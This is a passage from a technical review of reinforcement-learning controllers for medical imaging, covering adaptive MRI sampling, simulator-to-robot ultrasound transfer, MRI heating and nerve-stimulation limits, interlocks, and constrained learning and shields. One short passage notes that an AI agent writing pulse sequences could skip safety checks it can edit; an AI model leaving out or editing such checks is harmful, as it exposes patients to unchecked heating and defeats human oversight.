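The most carefully controlled test is the November 2026 study by Puglisi and colleagues, which found that patient-dependent policies had no consistent advantage over a single learned sequence used for every patient. They used fastMRI data for all three diagnostic tasks, repeated each training run with five random seeds, and changed one design choice at a time. A separate neural network estimated the probability of disease from the lines measured so far, and the reward was the fall in its error after each new line. The patient-dependent policies received k-space data, features of the partial image, or both.

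The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve as a percentage, averaged over the five seeds. A higher figure means the system found more of the abnormal slices with fewer false alarms.

| Lines measured, out of 128 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn knee cartilage, using both kinds of patient data | 45.4 | 51.9 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| Torn knee cartilage, shared sequence | 47.9 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 61.4 |
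| Fluid in the knee, using both kinds of patient data | 53.5 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| Fluid in the knee, shared sequence | 54.1 | 56.6 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| Brain abnormality, using both kinds of patient data | 66.8 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Brain abnormality, shared sequence | 66.1 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 73.1 |

The shared sequence scored higher than the patient-dependent policy in eight of the twelve comparisons. None of the gaps was larger than that policy's standard deviation across seeds, so the two performed about equally.

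Planning ahead made little difference either. A greedy policy, trained only on the reward from the next line, did better in seven of twelve comparisons than one trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method that also counts later rewards. The greedy policy's training relied on replay, which let the program try eight candidate lines from the same point in the scan at each step. On a real scanner, each of those lines would have taken time to measure.

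The diagnostic task mattered more. With only four lines, vertical lines through k-space outperformed spokes through its centre by 7.0 percentage points for torn cartilage. For fluid in the knee, horizontal lines outperformed vertical ones by 4.1 points. A hospital usually knows the clinical question before the scan, so it could pick a fixed sequence that suits the question without learning on patients.

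A shared sequence can still stop at different times for different people. When Puglisi and colleagues let the scan end once the disease network's confidence reached 95%, slices with torn cartilage needed an average of 30.2 lines, compared with 9.9 for slices without a tear. Much of the reduction came from slices from locations where tears are rare, since slices without a tear from the usual location of tears still needed 26.4 lines.

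Earlier work had reported clearer gains. In *Adaptive Sampling of k-space in Magnetic Resonance for Rapid Pathology Prediction* (2024), Yen, Singhal and colleagues trained a policy that picked each line using the data collected so far. It beat a strong non-adaptive pattern on six of eight diagnostic tasks, and on six tasks it came within 2% of a network that used all the data, while measuring only 8% of k-space. But the group had built the non-adaptive pattern by a different method, so the gain could have come from better training rather than adaptation. Puglisi and colleagues checked this by running the original code with a version of the policy whose only input was the number of lines left. Across five seeds and three knee conditions, this simpler version matched or exceeded the original.

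*On learning adaptive acquisition policies for undersampled multi-coil MRI reconstruction* (2022), by Bakker, Muckley and colleagues, reported a similar result. When the scanner measured an eighth of the lines, the learned policy reached an image-similarity score of 93.26, compared with 91.37 for the best alternative. When it measured a quarter, there was practically no difference. Although the policy could adapt to each patient, the best versions had learned to ignore the patient's data and use the same distribution of lines for everyone.

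Other results suggest that adapting to each patient may still help. Pineda and colleagues' shared sequence slightly outperformed their patient-specific one on most measures. But an "oracle" that could see the complete image did much better than both, and its choices varied widely between patients. The group therefore attributed the patient-specific sequence's weak result to unstable training. This argument is suggestive, but the oracle used information that no scanner has during a scan. *Experimental design for MRI by greedy policy search* (2020) also links the weaker results of some long-horizon policies to a failure to adapt, which it attributes to noisier training signals.

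Two more papers make a case for adapting the sampling pattern to each patient. *Vision-Language Model-Guided Deep Unrolling Enables Personalized, Fast MRI* (2026) reports that patient-specific sampling, guided by a model's estimate of where an abnormality might be, consistently gave better images than one learned pattern for everyone. This result could differ from that of Puglisi and colleagues because the policy had that extra information, or because it was scored on image quality rather than diagnostic accuracy. *Learning Where and How Much to Sample* (2026) shows sampling patterns that vary between patients, but variation alone does not show that the patients benefit.

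Stored scans can settle this disagreement, because complete k-space data allow a fair comparison of any two line-choosing policies on the same patients. The results are much less informative about flip angles and timings, where the live T2 experiments on volunteers showed a clear gain from adapting them.

### From a simulator to a real machine

A controller trained in simulation learns what its actions do in the simulator, and the real machine may respond differently. The best measurements of this problem come from ultrasound, where a robot can repeat a scan hundreds of times. In *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity*, Qian, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to move a probe to a chosen view of the abdomen. They trained it only on simulated images and movements, although they had used real ultrasound pictures to build the image generator.

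They then connected the policy to a real robot arm, without further training, and tested it on a phantom with a model liver, kidneys and blood vessels. The probe usually started within about 100 millimetres of the target and had 60 seconds to get within 3 millimetres and 5° of it. The policy succeeded in 390 of 400 trials, which were split equally among four views. All ten failures ran out of time. Eight of them were at a view near the tip of the liver, where the image may have contained fewer landmarks.

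The paper also explains when such a transfer should work. Let eₜ be the probe's average error after step t, in the root-mean-square sense. A policy that works in the simulator shrinks the error at each step, so eₜ₊₁ ≤ ρeₜ for some ρ below 1. On the real robot, near the target, the corresponding inequality is

eₜ₊₁ ≤ (ρ + C × K × L)eₜ + β

- L measures how fast the mismatch between simulated and real image changes grows as the probe moves farther.
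- K limits how far the probe moves for a given error.
- C measures how strongly an image mismatch affects the next error.
- β collects the errors that remain when the probe is still, such as image noise or slightly wrong brightness.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and β is 0.2 millimetres. If C × K × L is 0.1, the factor in brackets is 0.9 and the error settles at no more than 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 millimetres, which counts as a success. If C × K × L is 0.3, the factor is 1.1 and the inequality no longer guarantees that the probe approaches the target. Making single frames more realistic mainly reduces β, but does not ensure that the image changes correctly when the probe moves, which is what L measures.

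Qian and colleagues showed that a policy can learn the wrong response to movement even when its simulator is made entirely of real images. Their simulator stored ultrasound images from many positions on the phantom and returned the one for the probe's current position. They then made it return images from slightly wrong positions, except at the target. With an average shift of 5 millimetres, the policy trained this way succeeded in all 100 simulated trials but in only 69 of 100 on the robot. With a shift of 10 millimetres, it succeeded in 78 trials in simulation and 11 on the robot.

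They also compared their image generator with existing ones. The generator whose single frames were most realistic by a standard measure gave 92 successes out of 100 in simulation and none on the robot.

The group estimated L from recorded movements, and within each experiment higher estimates generally accompanied more failures. But no fixed threshold for the estimate applies across experiments. The controller succeeded 69 times out of 100 in the stored-picture experiment, where the estimate was 18, and 100 times out of 100 in the full simulator, where it was 133. A new simulator would therefore still need a test on the real machine.

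The paper suggests that the same analysis could apply to other sensors, but tests it only on ultrasound. An MRI simulator could also produce convincing brain images but predict the wrong change in contrast when the flip angle doubles. Good scores in simulation do not always carry over to real scans, as with the Erlangen sequence that ranked first in simulation and last on the volunteer.

### What phantoms leave out

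A phantom lets researchers test real hardware without risk to a person, and they usually know its properties exactly. But it has only one anatomy, feels no discomfort and has no disease unless someone builds one in. Researchers can reproduce some disturbances with a phantom. Qian and colleagues pressed the probe down with forces of 5 and 15 newtons, and the robot succeeded 94 and 98 times out of 100, respectively. It also followed the phantom when they moved it along a spiral and a square. A patient, however, may cough, tense up or pull away because the probe hurts. In an MRI scanner, someone in pain may start moving after ten minutes, just as a long search is beginning to produce useful results.

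Differences in anatomy can matter more than differences in image style. *SonoGym* (Ao, Moghani and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot that drills into a vertebra under ultrasound guidance. A policy trained with four image generators stayed in the safe region 93.1% of the time when tested with a fifth, the same as before. In a separate test, the group trained a policy on models of five patients and tested it on a sixth. Time in the safe region fell from 99.9% to 88.3%, and the average sideways error rose from 2.3 to 5.7 millimetres. Five patients are very few, so the obvious next step is to add more stored CT scans. That would not show how soft tissue gives way under a probe, however, because the simulated bodies are rigid.

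Healthy volunteers fill some of these gaps, but they are rarely typical patients. Huang and colleagues recorded the neck arteries of 32 people with an average age of 28, but doctors use this examination mainly to look for narrowed arteries, which are more of a danger to older people.

A controller meant for patients therefore needs patient data at some point, but engineers could train it after the scans rather than during them. A hospital could record complete k-space from consenting patients, or repeat a short scan at a few settings that experts had checked in advance. The data would include disease, movement and unusual anatomy, and would fill the gaps left by a fixed protocol. Larger archives would also help with rare findings such as fluid in the joint, which appeared in only 171 of the 7,135 knee slices in Puglisi and colleagues' test set.

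Live training is easier to justify when there are too many combinations of settings to try in advance. Four settings with ten values each give 10,000 combinations, and a controller that learned from each patient could concentrate on the promising ones. It could also adapt to gradual changes in the scanner's hardware or the mix of patients. However, within-patient optimisation can search the same combinations without carrying a mistake over to the next patient, and engineers can retrain a frozen policy every few months to keep up with slow changes. Live training would have to do better than these two methods combined, with the same patients and scanning time. No known study has made that comparison.

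## Physical limits that the controller cannot change

During live training, a controller will try some bad settings, which can harm the patient as well as spoil the image. In MRI, radio pulses heat tissue, and rapidly switched gradients can stimulate nerves and make enough noise to damage hearing. In X-ray imaging, every exposure adds radiation dose, and in robotic ultrasound, the robot can press the probe too hard. MRI scanners already have interlocks against some of these dangers. An interlock is separate from the controller and blocks or stops any action beyond a fixed limit. Engineers built the existing interlocks mainly for pulse sequences that people choose in advance, and a controller that picks its own settings would depend on them more.

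### Operating modes

The main international standard for MRI safety is *Medical electrical equipment* (2022), which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes as IEC 60601-2-33. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), sets out the standard's limits in *Safety Guidelines for Magnetic Resonance Imaging Equipment in Clinical Use* (2026). The heating limits cap the specific absorption rate (SAR), the radio power that tissue absorbs, in watts per kilogram.

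A scanner works in one of three modes. Normal mode is the default and carries minimal risk. In first-level controlled mode, some patients may feel hot or notice uncomfortable tingling, so someone must weigh the risk against the benefit before the operator deliberately switches the mode on. Second-level controlled mode is for research that an ethics committee has approved, and the operator must deactivate a safeguard, such as a lock or password, before using it.

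| | Normal mode | First-level controlled mode |
|---|---|---|
| SAR, whole body | 2 W/kg | 4 W/kg |
| SAR, head | 3.2 W/kg | 3.2 W/kg |
| Rise in core temperature | 0.7 °C | 1.3 °C |
| Gradient switching, as a share of the average level at which people feel nerve stimulation | 80% | 100% |
| Main magnetic field | up to 3 T | up to 8 T |

An examination counts as first-level when any one of these outputs exceeds its normal limit. A controller could therefore take an examination out of normal mode by changing a single setting. The standard requires a deliberate act by the operator to leave normal mode, so the software should not be able to make that change alone.

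The SAR limits apply to averages over six minutes. The average over any ten seconds may be up to twice as high. In normal mode, a controller could spend two minutes at 4 W/kg and four minutes at 1 W/kg and end up exactly at the limit. Whether its next action is safe depends on what it did in the previous six minutes, so checking each action separately isn't enough. If the room is warmer than 25 °C, the first-level limit falls by 0.25 W/kg for each degree above that until it reaches the normal-mode limit.

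For gradients, the limit depends on how fast the magnetic field changes and for how long. The average threshold for feeling nerve stimulation is

dB/dt = 20 × (1 + 0.36/t) tesla per second

where t is the duration of the change in milliseconds. For a change lasting 0.36 milliseconds, the threshold is 40 tesla per second and the normal-mode limit is 32. If a controller makes the largest permitted change in half the time, the rate doubles to 64. The threshold rises only to 60, so this one adjustment jumps from the edge of normal mode to beyond the first-level limit. Manufacturers may also derive their own thresholds from tests on volunteers. According to the MHRA, the absolute limits can therefore differ between manufacturers, models and even software versions, which means that a gradient setting learned on one scanner may not be acceptable on another.

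Noise comes from the same gradients, whose coils vibrate like a loudspeaker. Under the test in the IEC's 2025 interpretation sheet for *Medical electrical equipment*, 99 decibels plus the hearing protection value must exceed the average level over one hour, so a scan that averages 115 decibels needs ear protection rated at more than 16. Manufacturers may base the stated noise level on the loudest sequence in clinical use or on the loudest output the hardware can produce within its clinical limits, and they do not always specify which. Only the hardware figure would be a safe guide for a controller that composes its own sequences, since these could be louder than any in clinical use.

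### How settings combine to heat the body

For a radio pulse of fixed shape, the flip angle α is proportional to the strength of the radio field multiplied by the pulse's duration τ. The power absorbed rises with the square of the field strength, so the energy per pulse is proportional to (α/τ)² × τ, or α²/τ. With one pulse in each repetition time TR, this gives

SAR ∝ α² / (τ × TR)

Suppose a sequence produces 1 W/kg with a flip angle of 30° and a repetition time of 20 milliseconds. If the pulse's shape and duration stay the same, a flip angle of 60° produces 4 W/kg, twice the normal limit for the whole body. Doubling the repetition time to 40 milliseconds reduces this to 2 W/kg, but the scan takes twice as long.

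The Utrecht controller could double the flip angle in one action, which would quadruple the SAR, and two such actions in a row would multiply it by 16. This is harmless if the SAR starts low enough, but nothing in the controller's reward discouraged it. *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance at 3.0T* describes reducing the flip angle as the most common way to lower SAR and notes that this directly affects the signal-to-noise ratio. Where a larger angle gives a stronger signal, a reward based only on image quality would push a controller towards the heating limit.

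The interlock has to calculate the combined effect of all the settings, because a separate limit on each one would not work. In the example sequence, BlochGame's largest printed flip angle, 169°, would produce only about 0.13 W/kg with a pulse every 5 seconds, but 25 W/kg with one every 25 milliseconds. Even a 90° pulse every 25 milliseconds, which is within the limits stated for BlochGame, would produce 7.2 W/kg. A cap on the flip angle low enough to make every repetition time safe would rule out many harmless scans.

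SAR also depends on the scanner's field strength. The same sequence produces four times the SAR at 3 tesla as at 1.5 tesla, because the higher field requires a higher radio frequency and more power for the same flip angle. A policy that stayed at 1 W/kg on one hospital's 1.5-tesla scanner could reach the first-level limit on another hospital's 3-tesla scanner.

### From a proposed scan to a shutdown

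The safety path begins with the radiographer, who enters the patient's weight, and often height, and chooses the operating mode. *Next-generation MRI scanner designed for ultra-high-resolution human brain imaging at 7 Tesla* describes the automatic steps on one research scanner, whose supervision software matches that of a model cleared for clinical use in the United States:

1. Before each scan, a "Look Ahead" program calculates the worst-case SAR and compares it with the limits.
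2. If the value is too high, the program suggests changes to the settings.
3. During the scan, a monitor measures the power going to each transmit channel and the power reflected back.
4. If the scan exceeds a limit, the system aborts it.

Prediction and measurement both have a margin of error. *Specific Absorption Rate (SAR) limits* (2022), which appears to be a page from a manufacturer's scanner manual, gives the power monitor's accuracy as about ±12%. To avoid needless shutdowns, that scanner predicts SAR at 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, but in the worst case the monitor would still interrupt about 2.5% of scans. If the monitor detects an equipment fault, it disables the radio system until service staff resolve the fault.

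These checks already work with sequences from outside the manufacturer. *A vendor-neutral functional MRI acquisition protocol for multi-site studies* explains that Pulseq sequences also pass through safety mechanisms built into Siemens and GE scanners, and that designers can estimate SAR and nerve stimulation beforehand. But with manufacturers' own programming tools, some checks run automatically and others run only if the programmer calls them, so an AI agent that writes sequences could leave one out. In live training, the hospital would need to make every check automatic and keep it outside any code that the agent or controller can edit.

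A controller that chooses each pulse during the scan is harder to check, because the Look Ahead program has no complete sequence to examine. One solution is to approve a range of settings in advance, assuming that the controller will always choose the hottest combination. This is safe but restrictive, as the BlochGame figures suggest. The alternative is to check every pulse against the energy absorbed over the last six minutes, but each check must finish before the next pulse is due. In the real-time heart scans, it would have had to finish within 2 milliseconds.

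The hardware can also set a ceiling on heating. *Birth of the Coil* (2026) describes a head coil for a low-field scanner whose planned sequence would produce a local SAR of 2.5 milliwatts per kilogram. At the amplifier's full permitted output, the same coil would produce about 25 W/kg, which is 10,000 times as much and above the first-level limit of 20 W/kg for local heating in the head. That gap may seem unimportant with a human operator, but a controller exploring at random could reach the higher level. A smaller amplifier would remove the danger whatever the software requested.

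*System Characterization of a Human-Sized 3D Real-Time Magnetic Particle Imaging Scanner* (2023) describes a head scanner that uses this principle. Magnetic particle imaging differs from MRI in that it tracks magnetic tracer particles. The scanner's amplifier normally runs at its upper power limit, so a wrong input or failed component cannot push the field much higher. The transmit circuit is also tuned to one frequency, so an unexpected waveform loses power. An MRI scanner needs to vary its pulses more than this, so it could copy the power limit more easily than the narrow tuning.

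### What the interlocks miss

A scan within all the limits can still injure someone. Burns are the most frequently reported MRI incident in the United Kingdom, according to the MHRA, and can happen when the displayed SAR is acceptable. If a patient's thighs touch, for example, or a hand rests against a hip, the body forms a loop. The radio field drives a current around this loop, concentrating heat at the point of contact. Whole-body SAR barely reflects this heating, since the burn may involve only a few grams of skin.

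Patients often do not feel these burns at once, so a controller that learned from complaints during the scan would get no warning and might record the action as a success because the image was good.

The SAR that a scanner displays is an estimate that depends on the patient's recorded weight. In a simple calculation, a body that absorbs 150 watts has an average SAR of 1.5 W/kg if it weighs 100 kilograms and 3 W/kg if it weighs 50. If a radiographer enters 100 kilograms for the lighter patient, the scanner displays 1.5 W/kg and allows the scan in normal mode, although the true value is well above the limit for that mode. The controller cannot correct the mistake if it receives the same wrong weight. The MHRA tells hospitals to use current measurements, and for live training it would make sense to put a scale at the scanner rather than rely on the patient's memory.

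Even when the patient's weight is correct, the average SAR doesn't show how SAR varies within the body. *Feasibility study of subject‐specific, brain specific‐absorption‐rate maps retrieved from MRI data* explains that local SAR depends on the tissue's electrical conductivity and the square of the local electric field. Scanners with several transmit channels can estimate local SAR by simulating a model body. The 9.4-tesla scanner in *Magnetic resonance imaging at 9.4 T* used one adult male model with a twofold safety margin, which has to cover everyone whose anatomy or position differs from the model's.

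Checking local SAR quickly also requires computation that grows much faster than the number of transmit channels. Monitors therefore replace the full body map with a smaller set of "virtual observation points" that never underestimate the map's peak. Using fewer points makes the check faster but overestimates SAR more, so it rules out more safe scans. Fiedler, Orzada and colleagues (2025) addressed this with graphics processors in *Real‐time specific absorption rate supervision for a 32‐channel RF transmit system*.

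An optimiser can create hot spots while improving the image. Radio-frequency shimming adjusts the balance between transmit channels to make the field more even. The MHRA discourages it in pregnancy because, in simulations at 3 tesla, it could lower the mother's exposure but concentrate energy in the fetus. A controller that can adjust those channels and is rewarded for even brightness could find such a setting without any sign of harm in its data.

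Implants pose a danger that the ordinary limits don't cover. A metal lead can pick up the radio field and heat the tissue at its tip. Since 2022, the IEC standard has required most new 1.5- and 3-tesla scanners to offer output conditioning, which lets the operator cap the radio field and the speed of gradient switching to suit a particular implant. But someone has to know about the implant and enter the right values. *Read My Leads* describes a way for sensors in an implanted brain stimulator to measure the risk during a short test scan. The long-term goal is for the implant to communicate with the scanner, which would automatically reject an unsafe sequence. Until then, the interlock can't detect an undeclared implant, so hospitals should exclude patients with an uncertain implant history from any scan in which a controller explores.

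Long exposure is another gap, which the current standard widened. The previous edition required an automatic stop once a patient had absorbed 240 watt-minutes per kilogram, equal to an hour at 4 W/kg. The British Institute of Radiology (BIR) explains in *MR Safety advice 2022* that the new edition removed this stop after the US Food and Drug Administration objected strongly, out of concern for procedures that doctors carry out inside a scanner. Scanners now display an alert at 120 watt-minutes per kilogram and continue. A 90-minute search at 1.9 W/kg would trigger the alert after 63 minutes and deliver 171 watt-minutes per kilogram without exceeding the normal SAR limit.

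Nobody is in the middle of an operation during an add-on scan, so the reason for removing the stop does not apply. A hospital could restore a hard stop for live training with little downside. The limit should also count the energy from the clinical scan, since the patient's body has already absorbed it.

### Measuring the scanner from outside

If the software that predicts SAR has an error, a controller may repeatedly choose settings that look safe only because of that error. Settings with an underestimated SAR would pass the safety check more often than settings with the same true SAR and a correct estimate. They would therefore appear more often in the training data, and they would earn reward if they produced good images.

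An independent measurement can reveal such errors. *Experimental assessment of clinical MRI-induced global SAR distributions in head phantoms* (2020) describes a test that calculates SAR from how much a phantom warms up. The scanner can map this heating because water's resonance frequency shifts slightly with temperature. The scanners in the study displayed SAR values from 0.42 to 1.52 W/kg. According to the paper, the displayed SAR for head and neck scans can be lower than the value from detailed models, and some of the modeled values exceeded the 3.2 W/kg limit. A test like this could run before live training begins and after every software update, but a phantom cannot reproduce a particular patient's hot spots.

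A separate instrument can also check the magnetic fields that the scanner actually produces. In *Cross‐Platform Demonstration of an Autonomous MRI Field Camera*, Björkqvist and Pruessmann (2026) placed six small magnetic field probes on a cylinder 14 centimetres across and recorded sequences on two commercial 3-tesla scanners, a Philips and a Siemens. Earlier field cameras generally needed a timing signal from the scanner. This one worked without one by taking short measurements at random times, then testing different repetition periods until the measurements lined up into a repeating pattern.

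The camera reconstructed the gradients of every sequence Björkqvist and Pruessmann tried. The measured strength of the readout gradient was within 1% of the value calculated from the scanner's displayed settings. For a water diffusion scan, the sensitivity calculated from the recorded gradients was 797 and 798 seconds per square millimetre on the two machines, compared with a nominal 800. Björkqvist and Pruessmann also point out that the repetition time a user enters, 6 seconds in one case, may differ from the sequence's actual repetition period. A controller's log would contain the requested number, so an outside recording could reveal a difference that is missing from the log.

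The study does not yet provide an independent check on heating, because the researchers switched off the scanner's radio transmission where they could and otherwise discarded the data it corrupted. They describe shielding the probes and recording the radio pulses as the next step. The timing method also needs a sequence that mostly repeats, so a controller that varies its settings from line to line, as BlochGame's did, is close to the worst case. Continuous recording with alternating sets of probes would work for any sequence, but is more demanding. For now, a field camera could be used to audit a controller that has settled on one conventional sequence, but would be much less useful while the controller was still exploring.

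### X-ray dose

Heat from an MRI scan fades once the pulses stop, as blood carries it away. The introduction to the IEC standard describes a scientific consensus that there is no basis for expecting long-term harm from repeated exposure to MRI fields. X-rays, however, can damage DNA, and radiation protection assumes that the risk of cancer rises with total dose, which a pause between exposures does not reset. Every exploratory X-ray is therefore assumed to add to the patient's cancer risk, even when it stays below the machine's limits and causes no symptoms.

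An extra scan purely for training is much harder to justify with X-rays than with MRI. A safer design would let the controller redistribute exposure the patient needs anyway. *Adaptive X-ray imaging with reinforcement learning* (Boltz, Ratner and Webb, 2026) tested this idea on material samples at a research X-ray source. The policy, trained in simulation, had a fixed exposure time averaging 25 milliseconds per pixel, divided into three scans of 5, 5 and 15 milliseconds. The first scan covered the sample evenly. The policy then chose how to distribute the remaining exposure, and the program rescaled its choices to stay within the limits.

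On simulated samples with small bright patches, the adaptive scans had up to 43 times less error than an even scan with the same total exposure, and up to about 33 times less with patterns from a real measurement of gold particles. Medical images are rarely so sparse, so nobody should expect a similar gain in patients. The limits also allowed a single pixel to receive as much as 998 milliseconds of exposure in one scan. In a person, this could mean a high dose to a small area of skin even if the total dose stayed the same. An X-ray interlock would therefore need to cap both the total dose and the dose to any one area. The interlock would also need to apply across patients, because a wrong setting can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did in the CT perfusion overdoses in the United States.

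### Probe pressure

Force is easier to measure than SAR because a robot can carry a sensor where it touches the body. Oca, Lasso Velasco and colleagues (2024), in *Trust, Safety and Efficacy of Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Vascular Imaging Collection*, tested a robot that scanned blood vessels in the forearms of 31 people. A restraint held the arm still while a depth camera mapped its surface. The robot touched the skin with a target force of 3 newtons, pressed with up to 10 newtons to see which vessels collapsed, and then moved along the arm at 3 newtons. It used a conventional feedback controller that did not learn.

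If any reading went above 13 newtons, the procedure ended and the robot lifted the probe away. Earlier work had described common limits of 5 to 20 newtons. All 31 initial presses finished, but only 25 people completed the scan along the arm. The other six scans ended early because the force exceeded the limit. In the completed scans, the force averaged 3.09 newtons and ranged from 0.84 to 7.00.

In all six interrupted scans, the controller was already raising the probe when the force crossed the limit, but it had reacted too late. One possible reason is that it used a force signal smoothed over the last 50 readings, about half a second, whereas the safety check used every raw reading. Smoothing helps a controller move steadily, but the safety check might also have reacted late if it had used the smoothed signal.

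Participants afterwards rated the robot's safety 4.8 out of 5 on average. This is encouraging, but two-thirds were between 20 and 33, and the researchers had screened everyone for injuries. A force that a healthy forearm tolerates could hurt a swollen abdomen, so the right threshold depends on the patient and the part of the body. The safety stop also used the same force sensor as the controller. If the sensor had read 5 newtons too low, the controller would have pressed too hard, and the stop would not have triggered until the actual force reached 18 newtons.

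## Restricting trial and error during learning

An interlock stops a controller from exceeding a fixed limit, but many choices well within that limit are still bad. For example, a flip angle that makes a tumour look like healthy tissue may heat the patient very little. Researchers have therefore developed ways to restrict what a controller tries while it is learning. Each method's mathematical guarantee depends on an assumption that can fail on a real scanner.

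### Limits on the average

The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a cost for undesirable events and sets a limit on it:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

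J(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. In both totals, each step has γ times the weight of the step before it, where γ is slightly below 1.

A policy can satisfy a limit on an expected value even if some scans exceed that limit. Suppose an ultrasound robot presses with 7 newtons in 95% of scans and with 18 newtons in the other 5%. The mean is 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 18 = 7.55 newtons, so the policy satisfies a 10-newton limit on the average force, although one scan in twenty exceeds 10 newtons.

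A better cost is 1 for each scan in which the force exceeds 10 newtons and 0 otherwise. The average cost is the share of scans that exceed 10 newtons, here 0.05. Setting a limit of 0.01 on the average cost would rule this policy out, but would still accept one that presses too hard on one patient in a hundred. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for setting the limit at zero, because a positive limit mixes up the safety requirement with a tuning parameter of the algorithm. But it assumes that training happens in simulation or another setting where violations do no harm, so it does not protect patients during live training.

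Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy along the way close to the limit, as well as the final one. Their method allows only small changes at each update and predicts the cost of a change before making it. They proved that the next policy satisfies

J_C(next policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ caps how much the policy may change in one update, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose the next action. The bound can be very loose. Multiplying it by 1 − γ turns the totals into averages per step. If δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99, ε is 0.5 newtons and the limit on the average force is 10 newtons, the bound guarantees only that the average force won't exceed about 17 newtons.

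The method did much better than this in tests on simulated robots that ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. In the simpler tasks, the rate of violations settled almost exactly at the limit. This meets the method's own standard, but it also means that a policy tends to commit as many violations as the designers allow. Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by also counting the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon toward the limit. They found that simply subtracting a penalty from the reward was unreliable. In one task, a penalty weight of 1 led to massive violations, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

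Policies can also become unstable close to the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) address this in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an incentive that steers the policy away from the limit before it gets there. They tested the method on standard simulated tasks.

Stronger guarantees often apply only after a period of unsafe learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves zero violations, but only after an estimation phase in which any policy may be unsafe. The total violation is at most d × t_s, where d is here the largest possible violation in one episode and t_s is the number of episodes in that phase. This total does not grow with further training, which is reassuring for a laboratory robot, but on a scanner the first t_s episodes would involve patients. Engineers could run this phase in a simulator,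 but the estimates would then describe the simulator rather than the real scanner.

Learning can also take a very large number of episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that returns a nearly optimal policy with no violations after roughly SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, ε the permitted shortfall in reward, and ζ a measure of how much room the constraint leaves. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps, and ε and ζ both equal to 1, the formula gives 100 million episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors. Real tasks may need far fewer because the formula covers the worst case, but a hospital could not rely on that in advance.

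### Learning how hard to press

In *Safe Learning by Constraint-Aware Policy Optimization for Robotic Ultrasound Imaging*, Duan, Yang and colleagues applied a constraint of this kind to a robot learning how hard to press when scanning a spine for scoliosis, an abnormal sideways curve. In a preliminary test with constant forces from 0.5 to 5 newtons, pressing harder gave clearer images and raised a neural network's confidence that it had found the spinous process, the bony projection at the back of each vertebra. The group used that confidence, P, as the measure of image quality and penalised the robot by 1 − P at each moment. Training therefore tended to increase the force, and only the constraint counteracted this.

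The policy took in the ultrasound image and chose a force. At each update, its parameters moved from θₙ to the θ that minimised

η × (g · θ) + D(θ, θₙ), subject to p · (θ − θₙ) + J_C(πₙ) − d ≤ 0

The vector g gives the direction in which the image cost rises fastest, D penalises moving far from the old parameters, and p gives the direction in which the force cost rises fastest. If the expected force is 9 newtons and the limit is 10, the update may raise the predicted force by at most 1 newton. A second formula sets the step size:

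η = √(2δ / (gᵀFg))

The Fisher information matrix, F, measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the policy's choices. Steps are smaller in directions that change those choices sharply. Duan and colleagues set δ to 0.05.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on a phantom of a human upper body with a deformed spine inside. The robot learned separately at six places, three on the lower back and three on the upper back. It started at a force of 0.5 newtons, with a limit of 10, and made up to 500 practice runs at each place, with an update after every five. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method exceeded 10 newtons at some of the places. The constrained method stayed under the limit, and its final three-dimensional image of the spine was about as clear. The researchers graph the forces but do not count the violations, so it is hard to say how large the improvement was.

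The result shows that a constraint can change what a real robot does during learning, but it is weak evidence about patients because nobody was scanned. The paper also defines its constraint "by expectation", so the policy that presses with 18 newtons in one scan out of twenty would satisfy it. Five practice runs of that policy would all look normal 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To scan a person, the robot would still need a separate cut-off that checks every force reading.

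### Shields

A shield checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out and replaces it if necessary. An interlock can work from a measured limit alone, but a shield also needs a model of what could happen next. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define the permitted actions in a state s as

allowed(s) = {a : every next state that the model permits after a lies in W}

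W is the set of states from which some choice of actions can avoid danger indefinitely. Their example is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve can close again.

A shield can be placed before the controller, where it restricts the controller to a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices. In both cases the safety guarantee holds however badly the controller has learned, and the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under the model. But the proof covers only behaviour that the model includes. If a designer assumes that a patient's chest moves by at most 2 centimetres and a cough moves it further, the guarantee no longer applies.

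The shield has to stay on after training. Suppose a controller selects a flip angle of 60°, the shield substitutes 30°, and the image is good. If training credits the reward to 60°, the controller learns to keep selecting that angle, and a scanner without the shield would use it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the action the machine executed. A scanner's log should therefore record both the selected action and its replacement.

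Engineers would have to learn much of the model for a human body from data, which weakens the guarantee. Ao and colleagues added a learned filter to their simulated drilling robot. A network predicted how unsafe the next movement would be, and the robot stayed still if the prediction came too close to the limit. The drill stayed in the safe region 100% of the time for the five patients in the training set. For a new patient, it did so 89.8% of the time, hardly better than the 88.3% without the filter, and the average sideways error rose from 5.7 to 8.9 millimetres. The filter had learned from the same five patients as the policy, so it's not surprising that both failed on a new one.

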